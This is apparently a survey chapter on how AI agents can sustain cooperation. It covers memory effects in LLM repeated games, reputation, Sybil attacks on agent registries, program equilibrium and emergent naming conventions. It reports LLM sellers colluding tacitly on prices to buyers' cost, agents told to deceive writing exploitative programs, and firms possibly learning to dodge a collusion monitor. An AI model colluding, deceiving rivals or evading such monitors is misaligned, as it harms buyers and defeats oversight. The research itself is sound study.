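Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven models with published weights in four games, each lasting up to 500 rounds with a 99% chance of continuing. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. In the prisoner's dilemma, models that saw no past rounds cooperated between 3% and 82% of the time. When they could see one past round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time.

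Showing the models a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw two past rounds, but in 21% when it saw 80. With a longer history, a defection stayed visible for many rounds, and models kept responding to it. In another game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 past rounds with invented rounds of cooperation. The models largely went back to cooperating, so the length of the text was not the main cause of the decline. However, five of the seven models cooperated at or near 100% in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length of one round or more.

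Training may strengthen the effect. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared seven models at successive stages of training. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point before the models were trained to follow instructions, by about 8 points after that training, and by about 11 points after a further stage that rewarded preferred answers. Better records help an agent distinguish an attack from an accident, but only if it uses them to decide what to do next rather than to retaliate for past wrongs.

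### Partners that do not keep their names

Retaliation also requires that the same partner come back. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9, but each night there is a 50% chance that a newcomer who knows nothing of the past will replace its partner. If the agent defects tonight, it will face retaliation tomorrow only if the partner is still there, so its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Cooperation requires at least 0.5, so it fails even though the agent is patient. With the same discount factor, cooperation would require at least a 56% chance that the partner stays.

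Reputation can take the place of repeated dealings if a newcomer can look up how an agent treated others. In theory this supports cooperation as well as a lasting partnership does, but the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested made poor use of it. When the models changed partners every round and could see each new partner's recent record, they achieved only 32% of the gain from full cooperation. When they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, the figure fell to 23%. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all.

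A deeper problem is that an agent can abandon a bad record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for online pseudonyms in 2001, and *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) extended the analysis to AI agents that sell services. In the 2026 model, an agent with a longer and better record attracts more business. Each time it acts, it can work honestly, or it can steal part of the value customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. A better reputation therefore increases both the amount the agent can steal and the loss it suffers if it does. If a new identity is easy to get and trust is quick to rebuild, stealing can be more profitable than honest work.

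One answer is to make newcomers earn trust. Suppose established agents defect against every new name for its first two nights. An agent that cheats and changes its name gains 2 tonight but loses 2 on each of the next two nights, a total loss of 3.42 at a discount factor of 0.9. Cheating is no longer worthwhile, but every honest newcomer also faces two nights of defection. If half of all partners are new each night, a lot of defection remains.

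Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats. A deposit strengthens the incentive to be honest, but it makes honest work more expensive, and someone has to decide when an agent has cheated.

Copies make names even less informative. If a company runs fifty copies under separate names and its rival punishes only the copy that flooded the queue, the company can send a different one tomorrow. Punishing all fifty is a much stronger threat, but then one faulty copy can ruin relations for the rest. The company can also have its copies pose as independent parties and praise one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

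This is already happening in ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries where AI agents list their identities and collect ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders rather than working agents, and that Sybil-style manipulation of reputations was widespread on all three blockchains it examined. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that manipulating a score is very cheap, since the median fee per record is 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on another blockchain.

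Records of payments are harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rated sellers by how closely payments linked them to providers that a buyer already trusted. The data covered 157 days of payments on 16 blockchains, with 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the attacker 20% of the buyers' total spending, about 23 times as much as under a standard method based on similarities between customers. The same approach might work at the pool, where an agent could give more weight to a rival's long history with its existing partners than to praise from strangers. A rival could still build up a real record and then exploit the trust it earned.

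### When peace among sellers harms buyers

If the two agents sold processor hours instead of using them, both would profit from high prices, but each could profit even more by undercutting the other. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and repetition can solve it in the same way. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

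*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which two simple learning programs set prices by trial and error, with no way to communicate. The programs learned to charge more than competition would allow, to punish price cuts, and then to return to the high price. Fish and colleagues later put GPT-4 agents in the same market and told them only to maximise long-run profit. These agents also quickly reached high prices, and they mentioned the danger of a price war in their written plans. Small changes in the instructions affected how high the prices went.

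Lee extended the market to four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. If each seller sets the best price for itself in a single round, they all charge 1.33. A monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05 and earn about two and a half times as much. If all four charge 2.05, one seller gains most by cutting its price to about 1.61, which would raise its profit for the round from 0.20 to about 0.36. Under grim trigger, collusion requires a minimum discount factor of about 0.56 with four sellers and 0.39 with two, so, like peace at the pool, it is harder to sustain with more parties.

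Lee filled the market with inexpensive models from one developer at a time and ran each version 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The sellers captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion when all were Claude models, 72% when all were Gemini and 24% when all were DeepSeek. The GPT sellers captured none, but their customers did not benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models from different developers did not reliably reduce collusion.

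At the monopoly price, 24% of potential buyers stay out of this market, compared with 2% at the competitive price. The value that buyers get beyond what they pay falls from about 1.02 to 0.36 per potential buyer. The four sellers together gain 0.48 from this modus vivendi, which is less than the 0.66 lost by the buyers, who are not party to it.

High prices alone do not prove that retaliation is keeping them high. Some economists argue that learning programs can get stuck at high prices because they haven't tried enough alternatives. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut only about one time in five once prices had settled, so the threat of retaliation was weak. The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed are better evidence of retaliation than the high prices are. Lee also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of German petrol stations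 in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested two ways to curb collusion. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods, and could collude by dividing the goods between them. They ran 90 games under each of three regimes, using three models and every pairing of them. Severe collusion was the outcome in 50% of games without any rules, 44% with a written ban in the firms' instructions, and 5.6% with a program that monitored the market and imposed warnings, escalating fines and suspensions.

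The ban had little effect because breaking it carried no penalty. A sanction deters a selfish firm when the chance of triggering it times the expected penalty is at least the gain from collusion. If collusion earns an extra 100 and the program detects it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 400.

The program detected collusion partly by measuring market concentration, and the researchers judged its success with the same kind of measure. The firms may therefore have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered fines. The study did not measure whether buyers paid less. The remedy also depended on an authority that could fine both firms and suspend them from the market. In an anarchy, buyers would have to rely on whatever makes collusion among sellers hard to sustain, such as impatience, misread prices, or newcomers willing to undercut them.

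## Agents that can read each other's programs

Retaliation and reputation encourage cooperation only when agents expect to interact again, with each other or with others. If the two agents are selfish, share the pool for a single night and never meet again, both defect. But software can show a rival the program that will make its decision, which people mostly cannot do.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

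The philosopher David Gauthier explained why this might matter in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), although he was writing about people. He asked which of two dispositions a self-interested agent would choose. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff for itself, so it defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would give it a higher payoff, and defects against everyone else. Neither kind of agent cares about anyone else's payoff.

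If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them. They would have no way to choose their partners if dispositions were hidden. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

Suppose an agent gets 0 if it cooperates with a defector, 1/3 if both defect, 2/3 if both cooperate, and 1 if it defects against a cooperator. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and loses out. Both types get 1/3 when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 when it cooperates with its own kind and loses 1/3 when a defector exploits it, so it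 expects

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it exploits someone, so it expects

1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximiser does better when *rp* is greater than 2*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing by *rq* gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*

When half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than defectors only if *p* is more than three times *q*. If they cooperate with each other 60% of the time, for example, defectors must fool them less than 20% of the time. When only a tenth of the population is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11. With a ratio of 4, constrained maximisers do better only if they make up more than a third of the population, so a small group would die out while a large group would thrive.

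Critics objected that choosing a disposition is different from acting on it. Even if an agent benefits from being disposed to cooperate, it would still gain more by defecting when it is time to act, and a rational person could reconsider. This problem is serious for people but less so for a program that runs exactly as written, because the only choice left is the designer's choice of which program to submit.

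### Danielson's robots

Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) turned Gauthier's argument into working programs. His robots, written in Prolog, played tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and of Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides. They could test each other's principles before moving, so recognition depended on what one program could find out about another.

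The table shows the main types. The scores are illustrative, not Danielson's own. They use the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each robot plays once against every type, including a copy of itself.

| Robot | What it tests for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Nothing, and always cooperates | 1.5 |
| Unconditional defector | Nothing, and always defects | 2.0 |
| Conditional cooperator | Whether the other will cooperate with it | 2.5 |
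| Reciprocal cooperator | Whether the other will cooperate only if it does so too | 3.0 |

The conditional cooperator is Gauthier's constrained maximiser. The reciprocal cooperator did best because it cooperates only when it has to. It cooperates with conditional cooperators and other reciprocal cooperators, but exploits unconditional cooperators, which would have cooperated anyway. Danielson followed his chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one titled "A Moral Monster?"

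Testing matters because an exploiter cannot pass just by seeming friendly, and copying matters because it lets successful principles spread. If these robots copied whichever principle scored highest, the unconditional cooperators would soon disappear. The defectors would then have nobody left to exploit, and the conditional and reciprocal cooperators would score the same.

An encyclopedia entry on the field, also titled *Artificial Morality*, notes that early writers expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, and that later writers expected less. Game theorists can fairly object that Danielson's robots were not playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, since a robot's principle could change what its opponent did. The objection means that the designers were playing a different game, in which each move is a program, but it does not make the robots' cooperation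 irrational, because that game has its own equilibria.

### Exact copies

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among programs that can read each other's code before acting. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general theory in 2004. In the simplest example, which J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described in the 1980s, a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both companies submit this program, each gets 3. If one company switched to any other program, its opponent would defect and it would get at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even if the agents never meet again.

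This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two programs defect, even though comments don't change what a program does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compared a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

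### Programs that look for proofs

Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, a program that chooses its move based on what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, with statements about programs translated into arithmetic. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, so Gauthier's *q* is zero.

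When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. Suppose one company writes FairBot in Python and another writes it in Java. Let A be the statement "the Python program cooperates" and B the statement "the Java program cooperates".

1. The Java program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
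2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Step 2 relied only on the two programs' code and simple logic. Arithmetic can therefore prove the statement "if 'A and B' is provable, then 'A and B' is true".
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. So a proof of "A and B" exists.
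5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem is surprising, but the idea behind it is short. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. Arithmetic can then prove both L and the fact that L is provable, and from these it can prove S. We assumed that if S is provable, then it is true, so S is true. We have now proved that if L is provable, then S is true, which is what L states. So L is provable, and therefore so is S.

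The programs cooperate because each needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, although mutual defection would have seemed just as consistent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. This program defects against its own copy, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot, because the same argument now produces a proof of defection. When it meets a FairBot-like program, it cooperates and the other defects. Duclaux and colleagues were the first to prove this, and they checked their results in the proof-checking language Lean.

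The original FairBot may search for a proof forever, but a real program has to stop. Critch extended Löb's theorem to searches limited to proofs up to a fixed length, and showed that FairBots with this limit still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators, much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. Barasz and colleagues defended this with the example of a cold virus that "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse. Nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. No program, including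 PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

### Running the other program

An agent could also find out what its rival will do by running the rival's program. But if both programs do this, neither finishes, because each runs the other, which runs the first again. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this problem with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does.

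If ε is 5%, two such programs run an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates without running another simulation. Each program in the chain then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, until both real programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is much less than the 3 from cooperating.

Oesterheld compared this program to tit for tat, and with these payoffs the comparison is exact. If the rival cooperates with probability *x*, the simulating program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. When ε is at most one third, the rival does best by always cooperating. Tit for tat required a discount factor of at least two thirds, and the same condition applies here to 1 − ε. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds, so the agents can get the benefits of repeated play in a single meeting.

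With three agents, each program has two others to simulate, so the number of simulations grows without limit when ε is small. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, from which each can work out how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. Every simulated program starts at an earlier round than the one that runs it, so the process always ends. With this shared sequence, the programs can sustain the same range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows patient players. Cooper and colleagues also proved that programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain some of these outcomes without it.

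Two companies that chose different methods could still cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the simulating program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other.

### Language models that read and write programs

The programs described so far are only a few lines long, and researchers worked out by hand how they would behave. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could work out a program's behavior from its code. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers had removed comments and informative class names. It got 84% right when they replaced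 every name in the code with a meaningless string.

Gauthier's condition gives a rough idea of when such accuracy is enough. If each agent judges others correctly 88% of the time, two constrained maximisers recognise each other about 77% of the time, and a defector fools one of them 12% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 6.5, which meets the condition if constrained maximisers make up more than about 18% of the population. This estimate is optimistic, however, because none of the 239 strategies was written to deceive a reader.

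Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running the model Kimi-K2 write programs that received each other's code. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds each. Between matches, each agent could read its rival's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote the most programs designed to exploit or mislead, but did not score much better than their opponents.

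The programs made the most use of the rival's code in the first match. In later matches, the agents relied mostly on what had happened in earlier ones, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. When the researchers simulated competition between the three types in the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking the wrong colour, the pure payoff maximisers took over.

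These results show that language models can write strategies that respond to a rival's code, but not that reading code made them cooperate. Each match had ten rounds, so ordinary retaliation could explain much of the cooperation. A better test would have the agents write programs for a single round against a rival they will never meet again.

Later work has concentrated on writing programs that respond well to known code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini repeatedly revise a program in response to its partner's. It quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but its results in a foraging game were unstable. The partners in all these games shared interests, so neither had a reason to deceive the other. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes strategies as code, and its prompt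 can include its opponents' source code.

### Whether the program shown is the one that runs

A company could show its rival FairBot and then run a program that always defects. If the rival believed what it saw, the company would get 5. A sensible rival would therefore ignore the code, and both would be back in the ordinary dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if each player can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game.

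Technology can make a switch easier to detect. Some processors can sign a record of the program they have loaded, and a blockchain can run a program publicly on many computers at once. The agents must then trust the chip's manufacturer or the blockchain's operators, though neither needs power over the agents. Even a perfect check covers only the program it examines, so the company could still flood the queue from another machine.

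An agent doesn't need to know everything about its rival, however. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much a program could learn about which of eight programs it faced. When programs needed at least 50% confidence that they faced a suitable partner before cooperating, full cooperation became possible once a signal based on behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty. The signal had to remove 48% when they needed 80% confidence, and all of it when they needed certainty. The researchers chose both the programs and the signals, so a rival that could design its program to produce a misleading signal would be harder to deal with.

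Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results meant that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in one-off dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet". They considered it artificial to assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and noted that the proofs might take far too long to find.

### Programs that nobody can read

A language-model agent's decisions depend on billions of numerical weights rather than a few lines of code. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network that took a rival's weights as input would have to be enormous, and that the rival would then need a still larger network to read it. Very different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour, because rearranging a network's internal units changes the order of the weights but not what the network does. Proving anything about such a network's choices may be impossible in practice.

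Simulation avoids this problem, since an agent can run a rival's network without understanding it. But the rival would have to hand over its weights, and the agent could then copy them or search them for weaknesses. The rival might also behave well only when it detected a simulation.

A company could instead let a short, readable program make the decision about the queue and leave the rest of the work to the language model. This is probably the most practical solution for a choice as simple as whether to stay within half the pool. It would be harder to apply to a long negotiation, which requires judgement that a short program lacks.

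Agents might also cooperate without reading any code, if they know that they tend to make the same decisions. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied programs that see only a number measuring how different they are. Suppose an agent thinks that if it switches from cooperation to defection, its rival will do the same with probability *b*. It then expects *b* + 5(1 − *b*) from defecting, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation when *b* is at least one half. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the rival's. They think the agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself, unless its choice can affect what the copy does.

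In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models respond to such numbers in a single round of the dilemma. With no mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the researchers told them how similar the other agent was, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change coming before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs rather than the common good, so they appear to have cooperated out of self-interest.

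Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku also cooperated when the researchers said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded these meaningless scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A defector could exploit this by inventing a high score, so the score is useful only if it comes from a source that both agents have reason to trust.

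### Too many equilibria

Agents can reach a bad outcome even when their programs are perfectly readable. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs, much like the one for repeated games, so mutual defection and very unequal bargains are still among the equilibria.

Simulations provide some evidence that agents would avoid that outcome. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of the eight programs, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. When the programs could read each other completely, every population they tried ended in full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% did. It also matters less whether everyone chooses the same program, because FairBot can cooperate with programs that are written differently.

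But the programs in these simulations could only cooperate or defect, and did not have to agree on how to share the gains. Suppose the first company submits a program that floods the queue with a probability of one half if its rival is certain to cooperate, and always floods it otherwise. The rival gets 1.5 if it always cooperates and at most 1 if it doesn't, so cooperating is its best reply, and the unfair split of 4 and 1.5 from the repeated game is an equilibrium here too. If both companies submit such a program, neither is certain to cooperate, so both programs flood the queue and each company gets 1. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that programs like FairBot can turn other games into such bargaining problems, but did not show how to resolve them.

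## Conventions about who owns what

Two agents that each hold out for the larger share need a way to decide which one yields. People often decide by possession, so whoever already has a seat keeps it. Selfish agents can have reason to follow such a rule even without a court to enforce it, and the rule can work between strangers who will never meet again and cannot read each other's code.

### Hawks and doves

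The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the Hawk-Dove game in the 1970s, building on work with George Price, to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle disputes without using them. Suppose two agents want the same block of processor time, worth 4 hours of work to either. Each can fight for it (Hawk) or give way if the other fights (Dove). Two Doves split the block. If both agents fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser needs 10 hours to repair its corrupted jobs. Each therefore loses 3 hours on average (half of 4 minus half of 10).

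| | Second agent: Hawk | Second agent: Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: Hawk** | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **First agent: Dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

An agent does best by giving way to a hawk and fighting a dove. If the rival fights with probability *p*, fighting yields an average of 4 − 7*p* and giving way yields 2 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, so without a convention the agents settle at 40% aggressive moves and average 1.2 each. Both fight in 16% of meetings, and the resulting injuries reduce each agent's average from 2 to 1.2.

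Now suppose that one agent got to the block first, and both can see this. If both follow the rule "the holder keeps it, the newcomer yields", which Maynard Smith called the bourgeois strategy, neither gets hurt. An agent that is the holder in half of its meetings gets an average payoff of 2.

Neither side gains by breaking the rule. A newcomer that attacks gets −3 instead of 0, and a holder that offers to share gets 2 instead of 4. But the opposite rule, under which the newcomer takes the block and the holder leaves, is an equilibrium for the same reasons and has the same average payoff, so the payoffs alone don't explain why possession should favour the holder.

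### Property as a convention

The economist Robert Sugden used this game to explain property in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). He argues that property is fundamentally a convention, a regularity that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it.

Driving is a simpler example. When two cars approach each other, each can move left or right. Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, lists the three equilibria: both move left, both move right, or each picks a side at random. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, observed that British drivers who ignore the laws on seat belts and even on drunken driving still usually keep left. They do so because everyone else does. Fear of prosecution can't be the main reason, since it doesn't make them obey the other laws. Crawford (2022) quotes Sugden's general lesson, that "a society can be ordered without anyone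 ordering it".

Each claimant to a block of processor time prefers the rule that favours it, unlike drivers, who don't much mind which side of the road they use. Sugden argued that people settle on possession because both claimants readily notice which of them holds the asset. The experiment in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) supports this. People playing Hawk-Dove coordinated best when the possessor had earned the asset, and possession led them only to the rule that favours the holder.

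### Where possession stops working

The rule fails when the prize is worth more than the time lost to an injury. If the block is worth 12 hours, a newcomer that attacks expects half of 12 minus half of 10, or 1 hour, which is better than the 0 it gets by yielding. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents fight, although each would get 6 hours if they shared.

The same thing happens if agents recover from injuries faster. An agent with good backups might repair its jobs in 3 hours instead of 10, and attacking a holder would then be worth 0.5 even for a block worth only 4. Backups make each fight less harmful, but they also remove the reason to respect possession. An agent close to its viability minimum may also fight for a block that a comfortable agent would leave alone, since the block is worth more to it.

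The rule still holds when the two sides differ moderately in strength. With the original numbers, a newcomer needs a better than 71% chance of winning to gain by attacking a holder that fights back.

Both agents also have to agree on who the holder is. If each believes it was there first, both fight. When this happens in more than 16% of meetings, their average payoff falls below the 1.2 they would get with no convention. A signed log of requests would help establish which agent was first to claim a processor, which can run only a limited number of jobs at a time. Possession is much less useful for settling claims to data, because two agents can hold identical copies of a file.

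The rule is not fair, even where it works. The average of 2 assumes that each agent is the holder half of the time. If one agent always holds the block and the other always arrives second, the first gets 4 and the second gets 0. The second would average 1.2 with no convention, but it still loses 3 each time it breaks the rule while the other follows it.

Such agents could end the convention by attacking together. Defending a block is the holder's best choice only while fewer than 40% of newcomers attack, and if more do, a selfish holder should give way. Until enough newcomers attack, though, each attacker suffers losses from the fights.

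The rule also doesn't specify how agents should first acquire things. If the first agent to claim an idle block can keep it, agents have reason to claim blocks they don't yet need, and the effort they put into getting there first may use up much of a block's value.

### Rules designed in advance

Programmers can also choose a rule before the agents meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) called such rules social laws in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. Their first example has every robot keep to the right of its path, which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation or a traffic controller.

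They then worked out laws for robots moving between the points of a square grid. Under the first law, every robot follows the same fixed, snaking route through the entire grid. The robots never collide, even if they cannot see each other. But on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a robot might need almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighbouring point.

The second law requires robots that can see one point away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first, with odd rows running right and even rows running left. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip the length of one side takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

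A good social law must restrict agents enough to stop them interfering with each other, but leave them enough freedom to reach their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. They also found conditions that make the problem manageable.

They assumed that every robot obeys, and left open how much damage rogue agents could do. Whether selfish robots would obey depends on the law. Keeping right is self-enforcing, because a robot that drives on the left risks a collision. The junction rule is a form of possession and holds if a collision is worse for a robot than waiting. When no robot was first, the priority for columns decides which one goes. But the second law also requires robots to pause inside each block of the coarse grid, even when the way ahead looks clear, and a selfish robot might skip the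 pause to save time.

Designers of rules also influence who benefits. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had language models act as four buyers and four sellers, and changed only the rules of exchange. A central market that matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 56.4% for bargaining in random pairs. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. The experimenter's software carried out every trade, so the agents could not steal, although they could still make bad choices.

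### Conventions that language models form themselves

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models would form a convention that nobody had designed. They used the naming game, in which two agents are paired at random and each picks a name. In the main version, 24 agents chose from ten letters. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a wider population.

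Groups of agents reached a shared name with all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested. Three of the models took about 15 rounds, each with as many pairings as there were agents. In further tests with one of the models, groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

Groups settled on some names far more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had no preference. Given only Q and M, single agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias came from how agents responded to mixed experience. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases, while one that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, chose Q in only 45%. Asymmetries like this added up until the whole group used M.

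Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority, agents that always used the other name, to groups that had already agreed on a name. The table shows how many of these agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | To overturn the name that groups favour | To overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
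| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

With Llama 3.1, a group that started out agreeing on Q abandoned it without any pressure. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

With these payoffs, an agent that knew what the whole population was doing would switch only when more than half used the new name. Groups can tip much earlier because each agent sees only a few others' choices. If a quarter of the population is committed to the new name, an agent that remembers five partners has about a 10% chance of having met at least three committed ones. If it then switches, others become more likely to switch too. A large population in which agents copied the majority of their last five partners would tip when about 17% were committed.

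### Later tests

Critics objected that the models might be repeating published naming-game experiments from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues pointed to the collective bias and the tipping points. The bias is a reasonable answer, since remembering the published experiments would not lead agents to prefer M to Q.

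Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve small models that have published weights. Ten formed conventions, but some hardly needed to negotiate. In five of the models, all of the first twenty pairs chose the first name in the list. When each agent saw the list in a different order, these models still agreed on a name but took 75 to 129 pairings instead of 50. The agents seem to have shared a preference for certain names before they met.

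The tipping points also differed from the human range of 21% to 25%. Of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point, two tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%. For two other models, even a 40% minority failed to tip the group.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how often four models chose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The model's tendencies determine the outcome in a large enough population, though chance early on can affect it in small groups.

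Large groups, however, may not reach agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, who found that agents could agree on an arbitrary choice between two options only below a critical group size, which varied by model.

A minority's position in a network can matter as much as its size. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where some had many more contacts than others. On the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts.

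### From names to property

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that the naming game rewards agents for choosing the same name. The game shows that language models can sustain a convention when they are rewarded for it, but not which conventions they would form without that reward.

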